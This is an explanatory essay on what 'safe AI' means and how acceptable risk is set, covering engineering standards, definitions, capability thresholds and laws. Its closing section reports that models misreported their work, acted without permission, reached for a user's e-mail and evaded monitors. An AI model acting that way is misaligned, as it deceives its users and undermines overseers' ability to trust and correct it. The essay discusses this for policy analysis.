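General-purpose AI most obviously lacks a known function. A boiler holds steam, and a drug treats the condition on its label. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established risk management begins with a system's intended use, and that most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose models. Those standards suit an AI system that does one job, such as sorting loan applications. The developer of a general-purpose model also has to anticipate misuse, and Ziosi and colleagues find the methods for this immature. Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse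 their systems.

A stable design is easier to provide, because developers could leave their models unchanged and mostly choose not to.

AI has no counterpart to the boiler formula, since interpretability researchers can't calculate how often a model will fail. The aircraft method of multiplying failure rates doesn't help either. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, and a developer has a second copy check each answer. If their mistakes were independent, dangerous advice would get through once in a million answers. But the copies have the same training and will often make the same mistake, so the true figure could be close to one in 1,000. A checker of a different kind would help more, but the developer would have to measure how much.

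The accident record for AI is short but growing. Developers have logs of billions of conversations, which is more information about daily use than boiler inspectors ever had. But the harms people fear most haven't happened. Ziosi and colleagues write that rapid technical change has kept scientists from reaching a stable consensus about the risks.

No field needed all four. Drug regulators often approve medicines without an explanation of how they work. Reactor engineers had very few serious accidents to count, and they relied on physical models of a machine with one purpose. General-purpose AI lacks both a known function and a model that predicts its failures, so developers can't use one to make up for the lack of the other. A company that builds a system for a single task knows the system's function and can rely on trials, as drug makers do.

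The older limits also leave out some things that regulators couldn't measure. The FAA doesn't ask for a failure probability for escape slides and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary so much that it has been unable to define suitable scenarios. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A regulator could treat some AI risks similarly, for example by requiring a working way to shut a system down without first estimating how often anyone would need it. The comparison is limited, because an escape slide has a single purpose and engineers know what makes a good one.

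Sabotage is a more serious omission. When the NRC issued its safety goals for evaluation in 1983, it excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring those risks, though it intended to keep them very low by other means. Deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, since people may ask a model for help with weapons or computer attacks. A definition of safe AI copied from the nuclear goals would therefore miss much of what people want it to cover.

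### How aviation and road vehicles admit machine-learned parts

Some older fields now have to fit neural networks into their own rules. Aircraft software normally has to meet a standard called DO-178, which requires developers to trace the code back to written requirements and test it against them. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under this standard. That record is impressive, but it leaves out crashes caused by faulty requirements. On the 737 MAX, software called MCAS contributed to two crashes by doing much what Boeing had designed it to do. The fault was in Boeing's requirements, so the software hadn't failed in the sense that DO-178 checks.

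A neural network has no lines of code that correspond to each requirement. For small networks with narrow tasks, mathematicians can sometimes prove that the outputs stay within set limits. Levy and Perl describe such proofs for ACAS Xu, an experimental system of small networks that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 300 artificial neurons and takes in a few numbers, such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. A proof can show that a network never advises a left turn when an intruder is close on the left. The work grows so quickly with network size that these methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Language models are far larger, and nobody has written down the property a proof would have to establish.

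European regulators have taken a different approach for now and limit what a learned component may do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked with EUROCAE, a body that writes aviation standards, on how to certify neural networks. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It applies to models that finish learning before they enter service, and it requires developers to define the system's operating conditions. Under those limits, a network might help a pilot find the runway in camera images within a stated range of weather and light. The guidance would not cover a network that kept adjusting itself on every flight, because the version in use would no longer be the one engineers had examined.

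Carmakers already use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. In December 2024, ISO published a specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. It builds on two automotive standards, one for faulty parts and one for shortcomings in the intended function. Engineers derive the requirements for the AI component from what the vehicle must do safely. They treat the training and test data as part of the safety work, so they have to check whether it includes enough people in dark clothing, in wheelchairs or in heavy rain. They also have to argue, with evidence, that the remaining errors won't create an unreasonable risk for the vehicle as a whole. Missing a person in a single camera image can be acceptable if the next image, a radar or the braking system makes up for it in time.

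Industrial control has been more cautious. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in software at levels 2 to 4. A 2024 technical report by ISO and the IEC is more open to AI and sorts it into three groups. Engineers can assess the first group with existing safety standards and the second with additional methods. For the third, nobody has yet identified adequate methods. General-purpose language models would probably fall into the third group for most safety functions. Engineers can still use such technology in a machine if a conventional device keeps the machine safe whatever the AI does. For example, a switch can stop a robot arm when someone opens the gate to its work area, even if a neural network plans all the arm's movements.

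Levy and Perl propose extending the aviation approach to AI regulation in general. A public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then sample many inputs from that range and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, without needing to look inside the network. They demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system for vehicles. This division of labour is sensible because the authority has to state the acceptable risk before the developer starts testing.

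But their method measures how a network performs under random disturbances, not deliberate attempts to make it fail. It also relies on a statistical assumption about the network's confidence scores, which they say can fail when a language model reads text with random typing errors. Above all, the authority has to describe the range of inputs. For a braking system, these are roads, weather, speeds and obstacles, but a general-purpose model can receive anything a person might type, so its developer would have to restrict the model's uses before the authority could set the limit.

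## Safe from what, and is it the model or its use that is safe?

An authority that sets a limit on failures must first decide which harms count as failures. It must also decide whether the limit applies to a model or to each product built with it. People who argue about whether AI is safe often make these choices differently without saying so.

The label "AI safety" adds to the confusion. According to *Alignment and safety part one*, a LessWrong post, people now use it as shorthand for preventing threats to humanity's survival, although it also covers other concerns. But Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a survey of AI safety papers in which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. The rest concerned engineering problems and computer security, and about two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested practical remedies.

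### Three accounts of what counts

Habli's definition, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", keeps the form of the engineering definition but covers more harms. Safety engineers have traditionally worried most about physical injury, then about property damage and, more recently, about psychological well-being and the environment. Habli adds social and political harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. He includes both direct harm, as when a driverless car brakes too late, and indirect harm, as when a doctor harms a patient by acting on a diagnostic program's advice. A harm therefore still counts when a human makes the final decision. Read literally, the definition leaves out harm that occurs before anyone uses a system, such as poor treatment of the workers who prepare training data.

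*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety as a field of research. A project belongs to the field if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Work on biased hiring software or human extinction qualifies, and so does a study of data workers' conditions, because the definition covers harm during training. Research with a different aim doesn't qualify, even if it raises moral questions, such as who may legitimately hold power over AI, how to do justice to people whom an algorithm has already harmed, or how AI might improve political representation. Because the definition classifies research projects, a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular chatbot is safe.

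Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this wide field against two narrower conceptions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering. They argue that the focus on catastrophes separates problems with the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. The engineering conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

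Harding and Kirk-Giannini also imagine three research communities and conclude that the one that ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent will prevent the most harm. This is nearly true by definition. Real funders have to guess which projects will prevent harm, and specialists in one kind of harm may guess better about it. Someone who thinks extinction is a neglected and unusual problem could therefore want a separate field for it, much as hospitals have separate cancer departments. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still come first in their community if it had the most merit, though they suspect it doesn't.

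*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of "safe" has changed, without defending a definition of its own. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening in the meaning of words about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. It later came to include milder acts, such as unintentional or one-off ones, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague, which he calls horizontal creep.

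Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety science, which often defines safety as "the state of being free from, or not causing, unacceptable risk of harm". Harm here means damage to property, the environment or human health, including severe psychological injury. They argue that with AI, the meaning of "safety" has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include milder effects on people's mood and well-being. The baseline excludes these or treats them as secondary.

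Extinction is an odd example of a new kind of harm, since killing everyone plainly damages human health. Fearnley and Habli make a better argument when they point out that people who worry about existential risk also fear losing control over their own future, which could happen without physical injury.

### A chatbot that encourages a delusion

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded messages through his Wi-Fi router. The chatbot replies that he has noticed something important, and over the next few weeks it helps him decode the messages. He stops sleeping, stops taking his medication and ends up in hospital with psychosis.

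Under Habli's definition, this is harm, and the use of AI probably contributed to it. Whether the chatbot is unsafe depends on how often such cases occur, how badly they end and who has agreed to accept the risk. The man was already ill, so investigators would have to estimate how much difference the chatbot made, which Habli warns is hard with an opaque system. The company might say it never intended the harm. Dobbe rejects that excuse for known faults, because developers who know that a system can go wrong in a certain way can foresee the harm, and they shouldn't rely on ordinary users to notice the fault.

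Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research that aims to prevent such cases as AI safety, whether a psychiatrist interviews patients or an engineer measures how often the model agrees with false beliefs. A definition limited to catastrophes from future systems would exclude both projects. But their definition doesn't settle whether the company may keep selling the chatbot.

Under Fearnley and Habli's baseline, the answer depends on how ill the man becomes. A psychosis that puts him in hospital is a severe psychological injury, so it counts as a safety failure. Applying the term if he only becomes anxious and withdrawn is vertical creep, and applying it if the chatbot persuades thousands of people that officials rigged an election is horizontal creep.

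The boundary isn't clear, though. Fearnley and Habli list the worsening of mental illness as an example of vertical creep, and this man has both a worsened illness and a severe injury. They note that the law doesn't clarify the boundary either, because the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause psychological harm but doesn't define the term.

### How long should the list of harms be?

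Critics say the wide definitions cover too much to be practical. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and retain workers who had been laid off. An agency with all those duties might do none of them well. Fearnley and Habli, who quote both men, also warn of "safetywashing", in which a company presents a more capable model as a safer one.

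On the other side, *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) describes growing pressure from governments and researchers to add systemic harms to the list, because AI can reinforce them in ways that a valve or an engine can't. A short list has also missed a fault before, when OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update didn't measure sycophancy.

Much of this dispute comes from using "safe" to cover the whole list of harms. A developer can name ten harms and make a separate claim about each, such as that the chatbot reinforces a delusion in fewer than one in 1,000 long conversations with delusional users. Adding a claim about privacy doesn't make that one less precise. Fearnley and Habli expect the wider meaning of "safe" to improve safety cases because developers will have to specify which harms they have reduced and for whom.

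Separate claims also make conflicts between harms easier to see. A chatbot that refuses to discuss any strange belief will encourage fewer delusions, but it will also turn away frightened people looking for help. A company that reports only that its chatbot is "safe" doesn't have to explain how it made that trade-off.

### Safety as a property of a system in use

The same model that runs that chatbot would be unlikely to feed anyone's delusions while summarising contracts for a law firm. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer in the field of system safety, holds that safety depends on how all the parts of a system work together, including the people and organisations around the software.

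*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are at their worst. A partly automated car is in such a state when its driver has stopped watching the road, even if every component works.

Dobbe gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing its path. US investigators found that Tesla hadn't designed the system to recognise such a truck, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla could have improved the software that interprets the camera images, or it could have reduced the risk without changing that software by restricting Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic.

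Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A face-recognition system may identify people very accurately for a government that persecutes them. A weather model may be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get new measurements in flight and train for sudden changes.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical program meant to direct extra care to the sickest patients. The program used patients' healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The AUC in the title is a common score for how well a model predicts, but predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have fixed this problem.

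Kroll and colleagues also report that Boeing defended the 737 MAX's new subsystem to regulators by citing its successful use in a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways. They argue that good benchmark results are similarly necessary but don't establish safety, even for a large general-purpose model. They also reject questions about hypothetical future AI, because these can distract from the systems people use now. Rejecting those questions doesn't follow from the system view, since nuclear engineers studied whole reactors and still had to work out the consequences of a core melt before one had happened.

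General-purpose models are hard to assess in this way because of what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Unlike a bridge builder, who is limited by the strength of steel, a programmer can keep adding functions and the program may still run, so the practical limit is how much complexity people can understand. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous 20 years to faulty requirements, not coding errors. In her view, the worst problems arise when no one knows what a program is for or what it must never do.

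Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case of this curse. Developers offer one model for countless purposes, then try to correct its behaviour with further training and filters. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) makes the same criticism of claims that a model is safe because it was trained on people's ratings of its answers.

To find hazards, Dobbe uses four conditions for anything that controls a process, whether a person or a program:

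- It has a goal that includes limits for safety.
- It can act on the situation.
- It can observe the situation.
- It has a model of the process it controls.

In the delusion case, the chatbot can change its replies or suggest a doctor, but it observes only what the man types, so it can't tell that he has stopped sleeping unless he mentions it. A relative could notice, so a safety analysis should include the people around him.

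Dobbe applies the same conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials who used a risk-scoring system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The process did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family.

### A bar that rises with capability

Other definitions focus on the AI itself. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Dobbe quotes, defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". *Safe AI and moral AI*, a forum post, calls an AI safe if its behaviour doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans, and gives special weight to large catastrophes. These definitions suggest that a tester could judge a model before anyone chooses a use for it.

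Some researchers would make the requirement stricter as models become more capable. Janků and colleagues wanted to set the required level of safety by what a model can do, whatever its owner says it is for. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) gives a reason. A more capable system can do more damage, so society will reasonably demand a smaller chance of catastrophic failure. In the simplest version, people keep the expected damage constant:

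permitted probability of failure = tolerable expected damage ÷ damage from one failure

If one model's worst failure could kill 10 people and another's could kill 10,000, the second would have to be 1,000 times less likely to fail in that way.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* adds that as AI systems improve, people will probably rely on them more, give them wider permissions and check less of their work. So a system's capability gives some indication of how people will use it, even when its developer can't list those uses.

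AI companies apply this idea using thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a capability threshold at the point where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. A developer can argue that a model below the threshold is too weak to be dangerous, but has to add safeguards to a model above it.

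McDermid and colleagues describe an early Google DeepMind framework with thresholds for four abilities: acquiring resources to run more copies of itself, helping people develop biological threats, automating cyberattacks and accelerating AI research. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act uses a cruder measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

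A threshold defined by comparison with existing tools depends partly on conditions outside the model. If most laboratories start screening orders for dangerous DNA, the same model may give a terrorist less help than before. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore expects companies to revise their thresholds as society adapts.

### Where each approach fails

Assessing a system in use works well only if somebody can say what the uses are, which is hard even for car parts. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, allows engineers to assess a component separately from any particular vehicle, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that one of them had advised on. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel, use one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing all the arrangements was more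 complex than analysing one actual car. The developer of a general-purpose model has vastly more uses to consider, and customers keep inventing new ones.

Dobbe advises avoiding general-purpose AI in many safety-critical settings and building something simpler. A hospital can follow that advice, but the advice doesn't stop a criminal from downloading a model's parameters, removing its trained refusals and building a system that no safety engineer will ever see.

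AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* argues, by contrast, that publishing a model's parameters might not make much difference to safety if the defences have to be somewhere other than in the model. It recommends measuring marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it.

Measuring marginal risk is sensible, but publishing a model's parameters makes little difference only if the important defences remain in place afterwards. E-mail filters and laboratory checks do remain, but the company can no longer monitor use or withdraw the service. People who think safety belongs to the whole system therefore have good reason to treat publishing the parameters differently from offering the model as a service.

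Judging the model alone doesn't work when the same ability can help or harm. An AI system that finds security flaws can help a bank repair its software and a thief break into it. If the developer removes the ability, the bank loses a defence. If the developer keeps it and trains the model to refuse suspicious requests, the model will help some thieves and refuse some banks because, as AI Snake Oil points out, it lacks the context to judge what is safe. McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. The model might use this ability to produce pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer, so the risks and benefits depend on the application.

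Capability is also a poor guide to harms that require little of it. A fairly weak chatbot can agree with a deluded man as readily as a strong one. The GPT-4o update caused trouble by flattering people, which takes no special skill. If safety requirements depended only on capability, a developer could meet them all and still release a chatbot that makes vulnerable people ill.

### Can the two be combined?

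Developers can combine the two approaches by matching each test to the harm. Some dangers, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, depend little on the setting. A developer can test for these before anyone builds a product, and the requirement can become stricter as the possible damage grows. Delusions and biased hiring depend much more on who uses the system and how, so whoever builds the product has to assess them in the setting where it is used.

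The developer's tests can still save the product's builder some work. If a developer publishes how often its model agrees with delusional statements in long conversations, and the test conditions, a company that makes a companion app could start from that figure. It would then have to test again, because its app remembers past conversations, plays a devoted friend and attracts lonely people.

When an ability can both help and harm, safety can depend on who has access to it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set stronger controls as capability rises but say little about who may obtain the capability. It proposes using the same thresholds to decide who gets access. A bank's security team might get the full ability to find security flaws after an identity check, while the public gets a restricted version. Both groups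 could be using the same model, but within systems that have different safeguards.

McDermid and colleagues suggest another connection, through safety cases. At one level of Google DeepMind's framework, a safety case had to show that incidents would stay below a set number, but for biological attacks any number above zero is too many. They propose counting an incident each time a safeguard has to act, such as when a filter blocks a dangerous request. If several safeguards must fail before anyone gets hurt, developers can set limits on these early incidents and learn from them. This works only if the safeguards don't share a weakness that would make them all fail together.

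A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't choose who uses the model or stop them from removing its safeguards. Its claim that the model is safe has to hold even for the most dangerous system someone could realistically build with it. When an ability can both help and harm, the developer can't limit it to legitimate users like the bank, so it has to release the ability to everyone or try to leave it out. Measuring marginal risk settles the easier cases, because a model adds little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. That reasoning doesn't apply to the first model to cross a capability threshold.

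## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A developer that has measured how much danger its model adds still needs someone to decide whether that is too much. Engineers call the dividing line a risk acceptance criterion. There are four main kinds:

- an absolute limit, such as a maximum chance of death per person per year
- a comparison with a baseline, such as the models already in use
- a capability threshold, which obliges a developer to add safeguards once a model can do a particular dangerous thing
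- a balance of benefits against risks

### Absolute limits and disasters

An absolute limit works only if it suits the kind of accident. British nuclear inspectors seek no further improvements once a person's yearly risk of death from an accident is below one in a million. Suppose a government borrowed that figure for an AI disaster that would kill everyone on Earth. With 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be:

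8,000,000,000 × (1 in 1,000,000) = 8,000 a year

If the deaths came from unconnected accidents, about 8,000 people would die every year, less than 1% of the number killed on the world's roads. If they came from a single disaster, almost every year would pass without a death, but humanity would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out within a century. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would allow both or neither. Most people would still find the second case much worse, because it would leave nobody to recover and prevent all later generations from existing.

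Regulators of chemical plants face a smaller version of this problem. Staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) should consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go", according to legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore has a separate criterion for disasters. Under it, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

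Suppose a plant is surrounded by ten villages of 50 people each. Once in 1,000 years it releases a poisonous cloud, and the wind carries the cloud to one of the villages and kills everyone there. Each villager has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this way each year, which is just within HSE's upper limit for a member of the public. But an accident that kills 50 people happens five times as often as the disaster criterion permits.

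Dutch guidelines are stricter still, accepting an accident with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years but one with at least 100 deaths only once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer, so each death counts for more in a large accident than in a small one. One objection is that 100 deaths in separate accidents are as bad as 100 deaths in one, and that money spent on preventing disasters might save more lives on the roads. The usual defence is that, beyond the deaths, a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community.

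HSE doesn't treat its disaster criterion as a strict rule. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's policy is not to force companies to reduce a risk that is a concern only because many people could die at once. Instead, it looks for cheap improvements that companies make voluntarily, and for larger ones when they replace old plant.

HSE never meant its criterion to cover human extinction, but extending it that far gives a much stricter limit than the one borrowed from nuclear inspectors. Fifty deaths in 5,000 years is an average of one death per century. At that rate, a disaster that killed 8 billion people could happen no more than once in 800 billion years. The nuclear limit would allow it once in a million years, or 800,000 times as often. Limits from the same country can differ this much, so governments can't avoid a decision about extinction by copying a number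 from another industry.

### How marginal risk can add up

Many AI developers compare their models with a baseline instead of setting absolute limits. Transport regulators in Europe do something similar under a French principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. If a new signalling system is safer than the old one, the next system has to match it, so the standard can only rise.

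The standard for acceptable AI risk can fall. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers judge risk against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each comparison looks reassuring while the total risk grows unnoticed.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone will carry out a major biological attack. Every developer agrees to release a model only if it raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. The first release may raise the risk from 1% to 1.1%, and the next developer then takes 1.1% as its baseline. If every model uses its full allowance, the risk after 20 releases is:

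1% × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7%

Three companies that each released a model every eight weeks would get there in about a year. Nobody would have broken the rule.

Judging a model's risk against that of its rivals also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If two companies offer equally dangerous models, withdrawing either one changes little, because criminals can use the other. Each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the two models together create all the added danger.

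A fixed baseline prevents the accepted level of risk from rising gradually as each new model is compared with earlier ones. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, so models released since then don't make a new one look harmless. But OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that it may do so only if the overall level of risk doesn't increase. The condition is sensible, but OpenAI would have to estimate the overall risk while losing customers to a competitor.

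### What a capability threshold leaves open

Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies mostly express their criteria as capability thresholds. These are easier to test than a probability of disaster, since a developer can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. But capability is only one of the things that determine risk. For an attack by criminals, a simplified calculation is:

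extra attacks per year = serious attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × added chance of success

Suppose 20 groups a year try to use a model for a serious attack, 5% of them get past its safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success by one percentage point. On average, that adds one attack per century. If the developer publishes the parameters and every group can remove the safeguards, the same model adds one attack every five years. A capability threshold considers only how much the model raises a group's chance of success, so it gives the same result in both cases.

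A threshold also doesn't limit how much risk may remain once a model has crossed it. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Before release, a model at either level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient, but the framework doesn't give a probability.

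OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it rated the model Critical for its hacking ability. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws and also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers got access at first. The release may well be a good decision, because OpenAI says the model found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as serious and has begun to fix. Since OpenAI released both models, "Critical" describes what a model can do, not how much risk OpenAI considers unacceptable.

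Companies also use thresholds differently. In the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues reviewed, Meta stops development or withholds a model when the model crosses some thresholds, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use theirs to require stronger safeguards at each step. Two companies could therefore find the same ability in a model and make opposite decisions without either breaking its own rules.

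Most frameworks judge each danger separately. If a model could cause a disaster in 20 different ways, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance a year, the combined chance would be about 1 in 250 a year. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies rarely explain how they would judge the total. Risks as different as cyberattacks and discrimination are difficult to add up, but a developer could at least add the probabilities of dangers that all end in mass death.

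### Weighing benefits against risks

Some AI developers weigh benefits against risks, as medicines regulators do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta assesses benefits alongside risks, and Anthropic has weighed the two when setting its release standards.

This approach is reasonable when developers can estimate both the benefits and the harms. For rare disasters, the result depends heavily on a probability nobody knows. Imagine a model that would save 10,000 lives a year through better medical research but might help someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million. The lives saved outnumber the expected deaths only if the yearly chance of that pandemic is below 1 in 1,000. Two experts who put the chance at 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 will reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about everything else.

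Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, a method from climate planning that involves looking for an option that works tolerably well in many possible futures. In this example, a developer might give the model to medical researchers first. That would keep much of the benefit if the optimist is right and avoid much of the danger if the pessimist is right. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method is largely untested for AI.

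Even an accurate total can hide an unfair result. Braun and colleagues cite the idea of a "risk subsidy", in which a system makes people safer on average but behaves unacceptably in particular conditions. Driverless cars might halve road deaths and still hit wheelchair users more often than human drivers do. Consent is another difficulty, because someone who dies in an AI-assisted pandemic may never have used AI, whereas a patient who takes a risky drug stands to benefit from it.

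### The limits in current frameworks and laws

None of the main frameworks or laws sets a maximum probability of harm.

| Framework or law | Where it draws the line | Maximum probability? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical abilities, with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards | No |
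| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical capability levels", which call for stronger safeguards | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each developer defines, with a safety margin | No, but a developer may choose one |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Published risk assessments, as in California | No |
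| EU product liability law | The safety that a person is entitled to expect | No |

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show they comply with the AI Act. It comes closest to the procedure safety engineers follow, because a developer has to define its criteria, estimate the risk and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. But the estimate may be a word such as "moderate", and each developer sets its own criteria.

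The Code also requires a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say companies often leave out. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can answer 70% of a set of questions about weapons, and the model answers 60%. If users later find a way of asking that raises the score by 15 points, the same model will score 75% and count as dangerous. A company that expected this would set its limit for the test at 55% or lower.

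California's SB 53 uses almost the same figure for a disaster as HSE, 50 deaths, but unlike HSE it doesn't state how often such an accident may happen. It refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to an incident of that size, and it doesn't forbid releasing a model that poses such a risk. Large developers must publish a framework for managing the danger and follow it, or pay a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore holds companies to their own limits, but they can change those limits if they publish the new framework and their reasons.

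OpenAI now has separate documents for its own standards and its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of it to California and EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the threshold for a systemic risk in the Frontier Governance Framework is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The threshold for "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, so an attack that killed 500 people would be a systemic risk under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall below "severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework.

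New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the state dropped that ban when it brought the law closer to SB 53. The ban would have forced a court or regulator to decide what level of risk was unreasonable. Levy and Perl find that the EU's AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI treaty also don't state an acceptable level of risk in numbers.

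The EU's new product liability law uses a different test, under which a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The law applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, including software, and covers medically recognised psychological injury. Courts consider who the product's users are and how they can be expected to use it. If a companion app made for lonely people worsens a user's delusions, a court could ask what safety such users were entitled to expect, even if the developer never set a limit on that harm.

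This test can adapt to new products without a new law, but a court applies it only after someone has been hurt. A developer may not learn what people were entitled to expect until it loses a case. The threat of compensation is also a weak deterrent to the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a disaster that killed everyone would leave no one to bring a claim.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

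A developer can also refuse to release a model that no law forbids. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, says the model was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two kinds of test: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or tried to use outside services when that might be unsafe.

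Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain also described a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", or less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. For example, a lazy agent asked to update a website might give up if it doesn't have the password, but a more persistent one may search the user's e-mail for it when it should ask first.

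The decision shows that a company's own standards can stop a release, even when the delay hurts the company. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But it didn't give a numerical limit for the standard the model had missed, such as misreporting its actions in at most one task in 1,000. Jain compared the model partly with the previous one, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed a fixed limit or was just worse than its predecessor.

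The next release made the standard harder to identify. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Its system card, a technical report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it does what people want, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

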